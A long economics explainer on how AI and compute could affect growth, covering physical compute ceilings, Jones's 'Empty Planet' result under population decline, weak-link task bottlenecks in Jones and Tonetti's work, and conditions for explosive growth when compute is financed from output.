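### Physical ceilings

Even if money were unlimited, physical limits would eventually stop compute from growing. Restrepo uses work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to put the long-run ceiling at 10⁵⁴ operations per second. That is 10³³ times his figure of 10²¹ for current compute. Compute would reach the ceiling in 64 years if it grew 3.3-fold a year, or in about 290 years at an ordinary growth rate of 30% a year. Starting from the more recent estimate of 4 × 10²² would shorten the 64 years by only three.

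But this ceiling is far beyond anything that could be built on Earth. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature uses at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each operation erased one bit, 10⁵⁴ operations per second would need the power output of more than seven million suns. Computers that run colder or avoid erasing information could use less.

Energy on Earth would run short much sooner. If the world's AI chips had the same ratio of computing capacity to power as OpenAI's, they needed about 22 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year and computation per watt rose by a third a year, AI would need as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 170,000 terawatts, in less than 18 years. Growth at this rate would have to end well before then.

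Better efficiency can only delay the limit. Current systems use roughly 200 million times the Landauer minimum energy per operation. If their efficiency improved by a third each year, they would reach that minimum in at most 66 years, or sooner if each operation has to erase many bits. After that, conventional chips could do more computation only by using more energy.

### If compute stops growing

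If compute stops growing, output grows only through better technology. With a constant research share, the running total of research compute, Z^β, then rises by the same amount every year. If technology is growing at rate g₀ when compute stops growing, then after t years

Z = Z₀ × (1 + β × g₀ × t)^(1/β)

g_Z = g₀ / (1 + β × g₀ × t)

where Z₀ is the technology level at the start. After a long time, the technology level is roughly proportional to t^(1/β). With β = 3.1, a tenfold increase in the time spent on research then raises the technology level only 2.1-fold.

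The table shows two economies that were on their long-run paths until compute stopped growing. Compute had been growing at 119% a year in one and 30% a year in the other.

| Years since compute stopped growing | Technology growth after 119% compute growth | Technology level (start = 1) | Technology growth after 30% compute growth | Technology level (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.5% | 1.0 | 9.7% | 1.0 |
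| 1 | 17.6% | 1.3 | 7.4% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5.5% | 1.9 | 3.9% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 2.3 | 2.4% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.6% | 3.8 | 0.6% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 3.0 |

Output growth in the faster economy falls immediately from 158% to 38.5%, and to 3% after ten years. After 50 years, technology grows at about 0.6% a year in both economies, because the long-run growth rate is approximately 1/(βt), which doesn't depend on how fast compute used to grow or how much compute there is. An economy at the ceiling of 10⁵⁴ operations per second would slow down in the same way as one that stopped at 10²³, although its output would be vastly larger.

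Each doubling of the technology level takes 8.6 times as much research as the one before. In the faster economy, the first doubling after compute stops growing takes 6 years, the second 54 and the third 466.

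## Growth when the number of people shrinks

When people do all the research, technology grows at n/β in the long run, where n is the growth rate of the research workforce. This rule only works if n is positive. With n at −1% and β at 3, it would imply that technology gets worse by 0.33% a year, but in the idea production function even a little research improves technology. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) shows that when n is negative, technology keeps improving but never passes a fixed ceiling, so living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes, an outcome he calls the Empty Planet.

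### The ceiling on technology

Suppose the population falls at a constant rate d and research input R falls in proportion, starting from R₀. All future research by people then adds up to a finite amount, R₀/d. With a decline of 1% a year, that equals 100 years of research at the initial rate.

Z^β is a running total of research, to which each unit of research adds β. Its final value is therefore

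Z_final^β = Z₀^β + β × R₀/d

Initial technology growth, g₀, equals Z₀^(−β) × R₀, so dividing both sides by Z₀^β gives

(Z_final/Z₀)^β = 1 + β × g₀/d

If technology initially grows at 1% a year, the population falls by 1% a year and β is 3, the right-hand side is 4. The cube root of 4 is 1.59, so all future research raises the technology level by only 59%. If ideas did not get harder to find, the same research would multiply the technology level by 2.7.

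The table shows how the ceiling depends on the rate of population decline, with the same β and initial growth.

| Population decline per year | Final technology level (start = 1) | Years to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.14 | 305 |
| 0.5% | 1.91 | 86 |
| 1% | 1.59 | 49 |
| 2% | 1.36 | 28 |

A constant population has no ceiling, however small it is, although its technology growth slows towards zero.

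If researchers duplicate one another's work, losing some of them slows progress less, and p × d replaces d in the formula. In Jones's example of this case, with β = 2 and p = 0.75, technology rises by 92%. He says it takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to the ceiling. Those figures match his formula for a population decline of 0.5% a year, but he calculates the ceilings for a decline of 1%. At 1%, the formula gives 49 to 73 years.

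### How fast the population might fall

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the probability of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The population has already peaked in 63 countries and areas, which have 28% of the world's people.

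On this path, the decline before 2100 averages less than 0.1% a year, and there are still more people in 2100 than now. In *Terra Incognita* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the decline to start earlier. According to Chip.pl's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać?* (2026), they put the peak at about 9 billion around 2056, based partly on a comparison of the UN's projections with registered births in 37 countries.

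The ceiling on technology depends less on when the population peaks than on how fast it falls afterwards, which depends on fertility. Without migration, a population needs about 2.1 births per woman to stay constant, and the UN estimated the world average at 2.3 in 2024. If a generation lasts 30 years, fertility of 1.8 eventually shrinks the population by about 0.5% a year, and fertility of 1.3 by 1.6%. With β = 3 and initial growth of 1% a year, technology would rise by a further 91% at fertility of 1.8 and 42% at 1.3.

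Chip.pl describes an example from Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick of how easily fertility can fall from 1.8 to 1.3 children per woman. Out of 100 women, 11 more than before have no children, 13 more have only one, and none have four. Three quarters of the women have as many children as before.

### Objections to the Empty Planet

A smaller population has more machines and land per person, but Jones argues that this is unlikely to make up for the missing ideas. He notes that machines wear out at 3% to 5% or more a year, while populations shrink by perhaps 1% or less. Capital per person would therefore rise indefinitely only if the population shrank much faster than seems likely. Land does not wear out, but he doubts that a single person who owned the whole Earth would be extremely rich. If land and labour are poor substitutes, even unlimited land per person yields a limited income.

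*Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that seems to point the other way. Countries and regions with lower birth rates have more labour-saving patents, and such countries also have faster productivity growth. The paper argues that a shortage of young workers encourages companies to develop technology that replaces them.

This finding is compatible with a ceiling on technology. A country with few births can still use ideas from the rest of the world, so comparisons between countries do not show what would happen if the whole world's population fell. Acemoglu and colleagues also attribute their results to the decline in younger people rather than to population size itself. In Jones's formula, faster growth today raises the ceiling but does not remove it. If technology initially grew at 2% instead of 1%, it would rise by 91% in total instead of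 59%.

Jones lists several developments that could prevent the Empty Planet outcome. Death rates could fall to zero, evolution could favour groups that have many children, or AI could produce enough ideas to keep living standards growing. But he notes that living standards would fall if people also forgot existing knowledge at a constant rate.

He also asks whether governments should encourage people to have more children. Parents in his model have too few because they ignore the benefit that their children's ideas bring to everyone else. With his chosen parameter values, the population shrinks by 0.5% a year when parents decide for themselves. Under the best policy, the population grows by 1.16% a year and income by 0.43%, but people would have to spend 46% of their time raising children instead of 12.5%.

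After too long a delay, even an ideal government would not choose this path. As the population shrinks and knowledge accumulates, an additional child's ideas add less to what people already know. Once technology growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year, the best policy also ends in the Empty Planet. With Jones's parameter values, an economy whose technology now grows at 1% a year would reach that point in about 240 years.

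The best policy depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Jones assumes that an additional unit is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If it is worth only about 35% as much, and his other values are unchanged, the path of lasting growth disappears and the best policy leads to the Empty Planet from the start. Kortum (2022), in slides also titled *The End of Economic Growth?*, questions whether that outcome would be so bad, and is not sure he cares if the last million people are only 2.7 times richer than people today.

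### Replacing the missing researchers with compute

AI that can do research removes the ceiling by adding a research input that does not shrink with the population. Restrepo keeps the number of people constant, but his equations also work for a shrinking population. With the human terms included, they are

Y = Z × A × ((1 − λ)Q + H)

growth rate of Z = Z^(−β) × B × (λQ + S)

H is again the compute needed to do the work of all production workers, S is the same quantity for scientists, and λ is the share of compute used for research.

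If the population falls at rate d, H and S also fall at rate d, and the ratio of human work to compute falls at rate g_Q + d. If the population grows at rate n, the ratio falls at rate g_Q − n, which is positive as long as compute grows faster than the population. In both cases, output approaches a constant times Z × Q.

The same thing happens to the running total of research, Z^β. With a shrinking population, the human contribution can never exceed βB × S₀/d, where S₀ is the initial value of S. This limit creates Jones's ceiling. The contribution of compute grows exponentially, so the total eventually grows at g_Q and technology at g_Q/β, which is why neither n nor d appears in the growth formula.

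The next table compares two economies in which the population falls by 1% a year, β is 3 and technology initially grows at 1% a year. In one, people do all the work. In the other, AI can do everything, and compute initially supplies 1% of the resources in both research and production and grows at 30% a year.

| | People only, after 50 years | With AI, after 50 years | People only, after 100 years | With AI, after 100 years |
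|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (start = 1) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Technology level (start = 1) | 1.30 | 14.8 | 1.43 | 2,200 |
| Technology growth | 0.3% | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Growth of total output | −0.7% | 40% | −0.9% | 40% |
| Growth of output per person | 0.3% | 41% | 0.1% | 41% |

The last column illustrates the formula and is not a forecast, since compute would have to increase ten-trillion-fold in a century.

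The population trend makes very little difference to the economy with AI. Compute overtakes people as the main research input after 14.8 years if the population falls by 1% a year, and after 15.8 years if it grows by 1%. After 50 years, the technology levels in these two cases differ by less than 0.01%.

### Which kinds of growth survive

When the population falls, the economy with AI still accelerates temporarily before settling into lasting exponential growth. Technology growth first falls from 1% to 0.8% as the number of scientists declines, then rises to 2.5% after 20 years and 8.3% after 30. It levels off at 10%, following roughly the same S-shaped path as with a constant population.

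In this model, the growth rate does not rise forever as long as β is positive and compute grows at a constant rate. A shrinking population cannot change this, because people's contribution was already becoming negligible.

When the population falls, output per person can rise while total output shrinks. Without AI, output per person in the example ends up 59% higher, but total output eventually shrinks by 1% a year along with the population. After a century, total output is about half its initial level, even though the average person is 43% richer. With AI, total output grows at g_Q(1 + 1/β), and output per person grows faster, at g_Q(1 + 1/β) + d, because a shrinking population shares it. Output per person is an average, and since most income goes to the owners of compute, many people could receive much less.

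If AI did all the production and none of the research, technology would stop improving at Jones's ceiling, but output would still grow at 30%. If AI did all the research and people did all the production, the shrinking workforce would reduce output growth from 10% to 9%.

### Building compute with fewer workers

The formula does not depend on population only if two conditions hold. First, AI must be able to do every bottleneck task in both research and production. If an essential research task still needed people, the supply of that work would shrink with the population and hold back the rest of research.

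Trammell and Korinek describe a similar case in production, where machines can build more machines but consumer goods still need human labour. Suppose a third of the income in consumer industries goes to machines and the rest to labour, and these shares stay fixed. If the number of machines grows at 30% a year and the workforce shrinks by 1%, consumption grows at a third of 30% minus two thirds of 1%, or about 9.3%. Population decline permanently lowers the growth rate, but only slightly, from the 10% it would be with a constant workforce.

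The second condition is that compute keeps growing even with fewer workers. Restrepo assumes this, since compute in his model grows at g_Q regardless of how many people there are to build and power the chips. Today, people design chips, build factories and power stations, and mine the materials. AI that could control machines well enough to do all this work would satisfy the condition, if there were enough energy and materials.

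Trammell and Korinek show that growth can continue with a fixed workforce if machines can do all work, including building more machines. Growth then depends on whether the economy builds machines faster than they wear out. The argument doesn't depend on a constant number of workers, so it also applies when the population falls.

The economy still has to reach that stage. Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines able to do all work are possible at any cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. This requires wages to keep rising. With the values used here, wages in an economy heading for Jones's ceiling would stop rising at about 59% above their initial level, so machines that become profitable only when wages have doubled would never be built unless their cost fell. A shrinking population could therefore prevent full automation if it came long before the necessary technology.

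Existing computers alone would not sustain growth, since technology growth slows towards zero when compute is constant. If nobody replaced worn-out chips, compute would shrink and the technology level would again approach a ceiling. For example, if technology were growing at 10% a year when compute began to fall by 20% a year, all further research would raise the technology level by only 36%.

A gradual decline in population would leave time to adjust. A workforce that shrinks by 1% a year is 18% smaller after 20 years. Chipmakers and power companies employ a small share of all workers, so they could probably offset a loss of this size by hiring from other industries.

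## Growth when some essential research tasks still need people

Restrepo's growth formula assumes that AI can do every kind of research work. If an essential step still needs people, more compute speeds up only the other steps. The effect on growth then depends on how easily one task's output replaces another's, which is measured by σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 1, extra work on some tasks can always make up for less work on others, but each further reduction takes more extra work to offset. If σ is below 1, no amount of work on the other tasks can make up for a large enough shortage in one.

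### Compute and scientists with an elasticity of one

When σ is 1, compute's share of the cost of research stays constant. If this share is f, the research input is

R = C^f × S^(1 − f)

where C is the compute used for research and S is the work of human scientists. Compute grows at g_Q and the number of scientists at n, so the research input grows at f × g_Q + (1 − f) × n. In the long run, technology grows at this rate divided by β:

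g_Z = (f × g_Q + (1 − f) × n) / β

Suppose that f is 0.5, compute grows at 30% a year, the number of scientists falls by 1% a year and β is 3. Compute adds 15 percentage points to the growth of the research input, and the loss of scientists subtracts half a point. Technology therefore grows at 14.5% divided by 3, or about 4.8% a year.

The table assumes that AI does all the production, so output grows at 30% plus the growth rate of technology.

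| Compute's share of research (f) | Growth of research input | Technology growth | Output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| 90% | 26.9% | 9.0% | 39.0% |
| 50% | 14.5% | 4.8% | 34.8% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 30.7% |
| 3.2% | 0% | Falls towards 0% | Falls towards 30% |

If production were also split evenly between compute and people, output would grow at 14.5% plus 4.8%, or about 19%.

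Lasting technology growth stops when f is 0.01/0.31, or about 3.2%, because the contribution of compute then only just offsets the loss of scientists. Below that share, the research input shrinks and technology approaches a ceiling like the one Jones found for a shrinking population of human researchers. For example, if f is 2% and technology initially grows at 1% a year, technology eventually doubles and then hardly rises further.

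### When human work caps research

This result changes if σ is below 1. Suppose AI proposes drugs and people have to test them. If people can run only as many trials as before, a hundred times as many proposals are of little use, so the value of an additional proposal falls quickly. Compute's share of research costs therefore shrinks as compute becomes abundant.

With σ = 0.3 and the other values unchanged, the ratio of compute's share to the scientists' share halves about once a year. If compute starts at half of research costs, the research input initially grows at 14.5% a year, as before, but after three years it grows at only 2.2%. Compute's share drops below 3.2% after 4.7 years, and the research input shrinks from then on.

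The largest possible gain from compute follows from a formula in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Charles Jones, whose theory of growth Restrepo adapted, and Christopher Tonetti ask what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while the rest stay as they are. If those tasks initially account for a share s of costs, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

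The derivation starts from a production function in which output raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ is a weighted sum of the tasks' outputs, each raised to the same power. When σ is below 1, that power is negative, so a task with infinite output adds zero to the sum. Each task's share of the sum equals its share of costs. Making the chosen tasks infinitely productive therefore leaves 1 − s of the original sum, and converting back to output gives the formula.

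The next table applies the same calculation to research, using the earlier example of a shrinking population, in which technology initially grows at 1% a year, β is 3 and the number of scientists falls by 1% a year. Here σ is 0.3, and people do all the research until unlimited compute takes over some of the tasks. Scientists who lose their tasks either stop doing research or move to the remaining tasks, where they are equally productive.

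| Share of research costs that AI takes over | Gain in research input if displaced scientists leave | Final technology level (start = 1) | Gain if they move to the remaining tasks | Final technology level (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 1.6 | None | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.3-fold | 1.7 | 2.7-fold | 2.1 |
| 95% | 3.6-fold | 2.3 | 72-fold | 6.0 |
| 99% | 7.2-fold | 2.8 | 720-fold | 12.9 |

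Even in the most favourable case, technology stops improving at about 13 times its initial level. Under Restrepo's formula, with compute growing at 30% a year, technology would pass that level in 26 years and keep growing. A shrinking workforce therefore ends technology growth, however much compute there is, if people must do even 1% of the research. If production also had essential human tasks and σ was below 1 there too, output would eventually shrink with the workforce.

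With a constant or growing workforce, technology growth eventually returns to n/β, its long-run rate without AI, so compute has only a level effect.

### How past automation raised growth

Jones and Tonetti call tasks that hold back the rest of production "weak links". When σ is below 1, every task is a weak link and also a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense. Past automation offers some evidence on how fast weak links disappear.

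Their model divides production into a fixed set of tasks. As in Restrepo's model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Inventions provide new ways to do existing tasks rather than adding new ones. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

When a firm switches a task from people to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, as machines improve faster than people. In 1950, machines did only some tasks, and improving them at those tasks alone would have added less and less to output. Growth continued because firms kept switching more tasks to machines.

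To measure this process, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks firms had automated in each decade. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool rather than hiring research assistants to search the literature. For each industry, they asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed decades ago. They then asked it to estimate how far firms had automated each task at intervals of about ten years, allowing partial answers such as 35%. The average over all tasks is the automated share.

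The share of tasks automated in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. The rate was 4.2% in the computer industry, 3.2% in software and 1.6% in retail.

Jones and Tonetti combined these figures with official data on productivity and the incomes of workers and owners of capital, and assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Their results imply that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

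These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". If the true automation rate were half as high, the advantage of machines would be as little as 0.1 percentage points a year instead of 3.6. Better human work and other sources could then account for 1.1 points of the 1.2% annual productivity growth. The paper gives no standard errors, but Jones and Tonetti plan to calculate them by repeating the exercise many times.

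### Infinite productivity at a third of the economy

Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3. They cite a meta-analysis that found an average elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, and two recent studies that found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates should be upper limits for σ, because they include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines, whereas σ describes only how tasks combine.

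They also note that the income computers earn for their owners fell from about 4.3% of the value American businesses produced around 2000 to 3.0% more recently, although computing power grew enormously. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share should have risen.

Software accounts for about 2% of US output. With σ = 0.3, making software tasks infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI takes over half of all human work, which accounts for about a third of output, and does it with infinite productivity. They report a gain of 18% (the formula gives just under 19%).

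That figure leaves out what the displaced workers do next. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive as the people already there, they would double the work done on those tasks, and the gain would be about 48%.

The gain also depends strongly on σ, especially when AI takes over most tasks:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output if AI takes over a third of costs (start = 1) | Output if AI takes over 95% of costs (start = 1) |
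|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | About 1,100 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

### Two simulations of the future

The 18% gain comes from a fixed set of tasks. To study growth over time, Jones and Tonetti let the set expand and add an idea production function with β = 3. Research uses a constant share of the economy's output, so automating production also makes research more productive. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve human work, which makes it profitable to automate more tasks. The resulting output pays for more research.

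One set of simulations covers three possibilities for the tasks that are hardest to automate: machines eventually do every task, people always have to do 3% of tasks, or the share done by people approaches zero without reaching it.

In the first simulation, AI continues past patterns across the whole private economy. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines can eventually do every task. After that, the three paths diverge. Growth explodes if machines take over every task, but falls to 0.5% a year if people keep 3% of tasks, because Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work at that rate.

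In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth is 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual trend, so it is more useful for showing how long weak links can delay an explosion than for predicting its date.

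Jones and Tonetti have since revised these numbers. Slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), give 13% instead of 9.6% for 2040 in the fast simulation. Income per person in that year is 3.2 times the level on the old trend, up from 2.4 times. The slow simulation barely changed, with a gain of 15% by 2060 instead of 13%.

The elasticity has also changed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July blog post replying to the paper, gives it as 0.2 in the version it discusses. A lower σ alone slows growth, so other parts of the calibration must also have changed. At σ = 0.2, infinite productivity at a third of the economy would raise output by 11% instead of 18%. The latest version, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI*, came out as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in November 2026.

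### Whether automation will speed up

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint and AI researchers often do not. Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones and Tonetti's model but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. In Bayesian Investor's view, σ stops mattering once no weak link is human, so the forecast depends on how soon humans stop being weak links.

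The argument is that data on past automation are a poor guide because each past machine could do only a narrow range of tasks, whereas an AI system can transfer what it learns from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, which is too early to show much effect from AI. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030, and thinks energy or other non-human inputs will then be the main limits on growth.

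Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. At the historical rate of 1.7% a year, it would take about 170 years for that share to fall to 1%. At the computer industry's rate, it would take 70 years. To reach 1% by 2030, the rate would have to rise to 42% a year, ten times that of the computer industry.

General-purpose AI could make such a rate possible for computer work, because a new model can reach millions of users almost at once. Such a rate is harder to imagine for physical work, because someone has to build and install the robots. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night.

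Moll and Imas (2026) write in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Jones writes in the journal version of his essay on AI, published in Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all weak links. He began working for Anthropic, an AI company, in June 2026, after finishing the essay.

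### How uncertain the elasticity is

Bayesian Investor is right that σ no longer limits growth once machines can do everything, but until then it determines how much each step towards full automation is worth. If AI takes over tasks that make up 95% of costs, the gain is 3.6-fold with σ = 0.3 and 20-fold with σ = 0.5. Both values of σ are within the range of published estimates for capital and labour.

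The elasticity may also be higher over long periods than over short ones. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports a calculation by Jones and Tonetti for tasks worth 1% of output. A tenfold rise in productivity at those tasks raises total output by less than 1%, while a tenfold fall immediately cuts it by 68%. These figures correspond to an elasticity (σ) of 0.2.

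A loss of that size is believable only if people have no time to adapt. Neely mentions a November 2026 failure of Delta's system for calculating aircraft weight and balance. It delayed more than 1,000 flights, but crews found manual workarounds. Given years instead of hours, a company could redesign its operations to need less of the scarce task. A σ that fits sudden failures may therefore be too low for a forecast covering decades.

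Other evidence suggests that AI could become a worse substitute for people as it spreads. In *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues model AI that has to be trained for each task. Because training is a fixed cost, it pays off only where there is enough work to do. They estimated these costs for computer vision and project that 23% of firms, which employ 60% of workers, will have automated such tasks by 2035. As this happens, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI falls from above 1 to below 1. Estimates from the early years of AI adoption could therefore make growth look less constrained than it will be later.

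All these estimates concern the production of goods and services, while technology growth under AGI depends on the elasticity within research. This elasticity is harder to estimate because nobody can measure the output of ideas directly. Slides on this work from a Hoover Institution (2025) workshop give the same reason for leaving most kinds of research to later studies. People may be able to substitute one step for another more easily in research than in a factory. For instance, a good simulation can make some experiments unnecessary, though it cannot replace the last trial that a regulator requires before approving a drug.

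### Which research steps hold back progress

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) suggests, according to Charles Jones and Tonetti, that bottlenecks could limit AI's effect on growth even when it automates research and development. Like them, Benjamin Jones bases his analysis on the share of costs that AI could take over, which is easier to observe than the share of tasks.

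Under their formula, if AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for half of research costs, and σ was 0.3, the bottleneck in the remaining tasks would limit the rise in research input to 35%. With β = 3, the technology level would end up only 10% higher than otherwise, or 39% higher if displaced scientists moved to the remaining tasks.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that choosing what to investigate is one of the weak links. He observes that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Personal computers have 100 million times more transistors than they did in the 1970s, but people's productivity has not risen by the same factor.

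Testing hypotheses could be another weak link. If AI proposes hypotheses faster than people can test them, untested ones will pile up, and if the elasticity of substitution between proposing and testing is low, the extra hypotheses will add little to knowledge.

Laboratories could respond to a backlog of untested hypotheses by hiring more people to run experiments, or by using AI to choose the most promising ones to test. Restrepo's formula requires only that AI can eventually do the testing, and even a large backlog would not show that testing will always need people.

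The limiting step also differs between fields. AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, where research needs no physical experiments and a computer can check proofs written in a suitable form. Economics papers are harder to check. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* describes a University of Zurich project in which AI agents write papers on the effects of government policies. The researchers used another AI system to check 1,000 of these papers, and it found at least one severe error in 842. In a separate check of 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals, AI models and a human reviewer found grave errors in about one in ten.

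The two checks used different methods, and the journal papers had already passed peer review, so the gap exaggerates the difference between AI and human economists. But the error rate is high enough that someone has to sort the good papers from the bad. AI can do part of this work. In an experiment, the economist Alexis Akira Toda found that AI makes it easier to check whether a suspected flaw in a theory paper is real, but cannot yet reliably replace the human judgement needed to find the flaw.

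## When compute is paid for out of output

Restrepo's formula takes the growth rate of compute as given. But an economy has to produce its chips, data centres and power stations, and it can afford more of them when output is higher. If AI does all the work, more compute in turn raises output, and because of this feedback, Restrepo's conclusion that AGI need not cause a growth explosion fails.

### Why growth cannot stay constant

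The argument in this subsection is algebra from Restrepo's equations, not a result in his paper. Suppose the economy always spends the same share of its output on new compute, a unit of output always buys the same amount, and chips never wear out. Long-run output is proportional to Z × Q, so

yearly increase in Q = m × Z × Q

where m is a constant that combines the spending share, the amount of compute that a unit of output buys, and the constants that convert compute into output. Dividing both sides by Q gives

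g_Q = m × Z

Compute growth now rises with the technology level. Technology improves without limit, because research compute never shrinks and every year of research adds to the running total that determines Z. Compute growth therefore also rises without limit.

The growth formula leads to the same conclusion. If output and compute both grew at constant rates, a constant spending share would make the two rates equal. Replacing g_Q with g_Y in the formula gives

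g_Y = g_Y × (1 + 1/β)

No constant growth rate is possible for any finite β, however quickly ideas get harder to find. The only constant rate that solves the model is zero, and growth can't be zero while the economy keeps adding compute.

The path equation for technology shows how fast growth accelerates. It states that the growth rate of g_Z is g_Q − β × g_Z. Since g_Q equals m × Z, compute growth itself rises at the rate g_Z. In the long run, technology growth rises in step with it, so g_Z = g_Q − β × g_Z, or

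g_Z = g_Q/(1 + β)

This rate is less than the g_Q/β in Restrepo's formula because compute growth keeps rising and technology lags behind it. Output becomes infinite after (1 + β)/g_Q years, where g_Q is the initial growth rate of compute. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II explosion.

The table shows such a path for β = 3, with compute initially growing at 30% a year.

| Years elapsed | Compute growth | Technology growth | Output growth | Output (start = 1) |
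|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 7.5% | 37.5% | 1 |
| 5 | 48% | 12% | 60% | 10 |
| 10 | 120% | 30% | 150% | 1,000 |
| 12 | 300% | 75% | 375% | 100,000 |
| 13 | 1,200% | 300% | 1,500% | 100 million |

Output becomes infinite after 13.3 years. This would take 37 years with β = 10, and 133 years with β = 3 but initial compute growth of 3%. A positive β therefore delays the explosion but cannot prevent it.

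No real economy could grow as the last rows describe, because they require 2.6 million times the original compute after 13 years. Restrepo's premise that compute is finite at every date rules out infinite output but still allows growth to accelerate until something stops it.

### Automating production and automating research

In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek separate AI that automates production, which allows machines to replicate themselves, from AI that automates research, which allows them to improve themselves.

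Self-replication alone leads to fast but steady growth. If AI does all the production and nobody does research, Z never changes, so m × Z is constant and output grows at the same rate as compute.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate how fast this growth could be. In their model, the economy invests part of its output in AI workers and part in other capital, and technology stays fixed. Using US figures for the workforce and the capital stock, they find that output grows by more than 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than

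$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on hardware prices and an estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Saving 20% of output is then enough, which is a normal rate for a Western country.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. At 10¹⁶ operations per second, the low end of the range that Restrepo cites, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Cheaper chips since 2023 have made the condition easier to meet. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that machines wear out at far less than 30% a year. If chips wore out at 20% a year, an economy that added 30% to its compute each year would gain only 10% after replacing worn-out chips.

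Even slow technological progress turns steady growth into accelerating growth. Suppose AI does all the production, people do the research, and technology improves by 1% a year. Compute's growth rate then also rises by 1% a year, from 30% to 49% after 50 years. Aghion and colleagues showed in 2019 that fully automating production has this effect, which they call a Type I explosion. If AI does the research too, technology growth no longer stays at 1%, and the explosion becomes Type II.

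Automating research without automating production raises growth much less at the measured values of β. If a fixed number of people do all the production, output grows only as fast as technology. A 1% increase in compute then eventually raises output, and so the budget for compute, by 1/β%. With β = 3.1, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy, that is 0.32%. Each round of feedback is about a third as large as the one before, so growth dies down.

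### How much automation is enough

Growth can also explode before AI does everything. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several areas of research that make one another more productive. Their condition for explosive growth is

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of work that AI does: f_Y in producing goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in research on all other technology. Each β is the idea-difficulty parameter for that area of research. Here α is the share of income earned by ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, and is unrelated to Restrepo's α.

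Each term measures one effect of a 1% increase in effective compute, the amount of work that AI can do:

- **Production (f_Y).** Output rises by f_Y%, and so does the money available for compute.
- **Software (f_S/β_S).** More software research eventually makes AI software f_S/β_S% more efficient, so the same chips do more work.
- **Hardware (f_H/β_H).** More hardware research eventually yields f_H/β_H% more computation per dollar.
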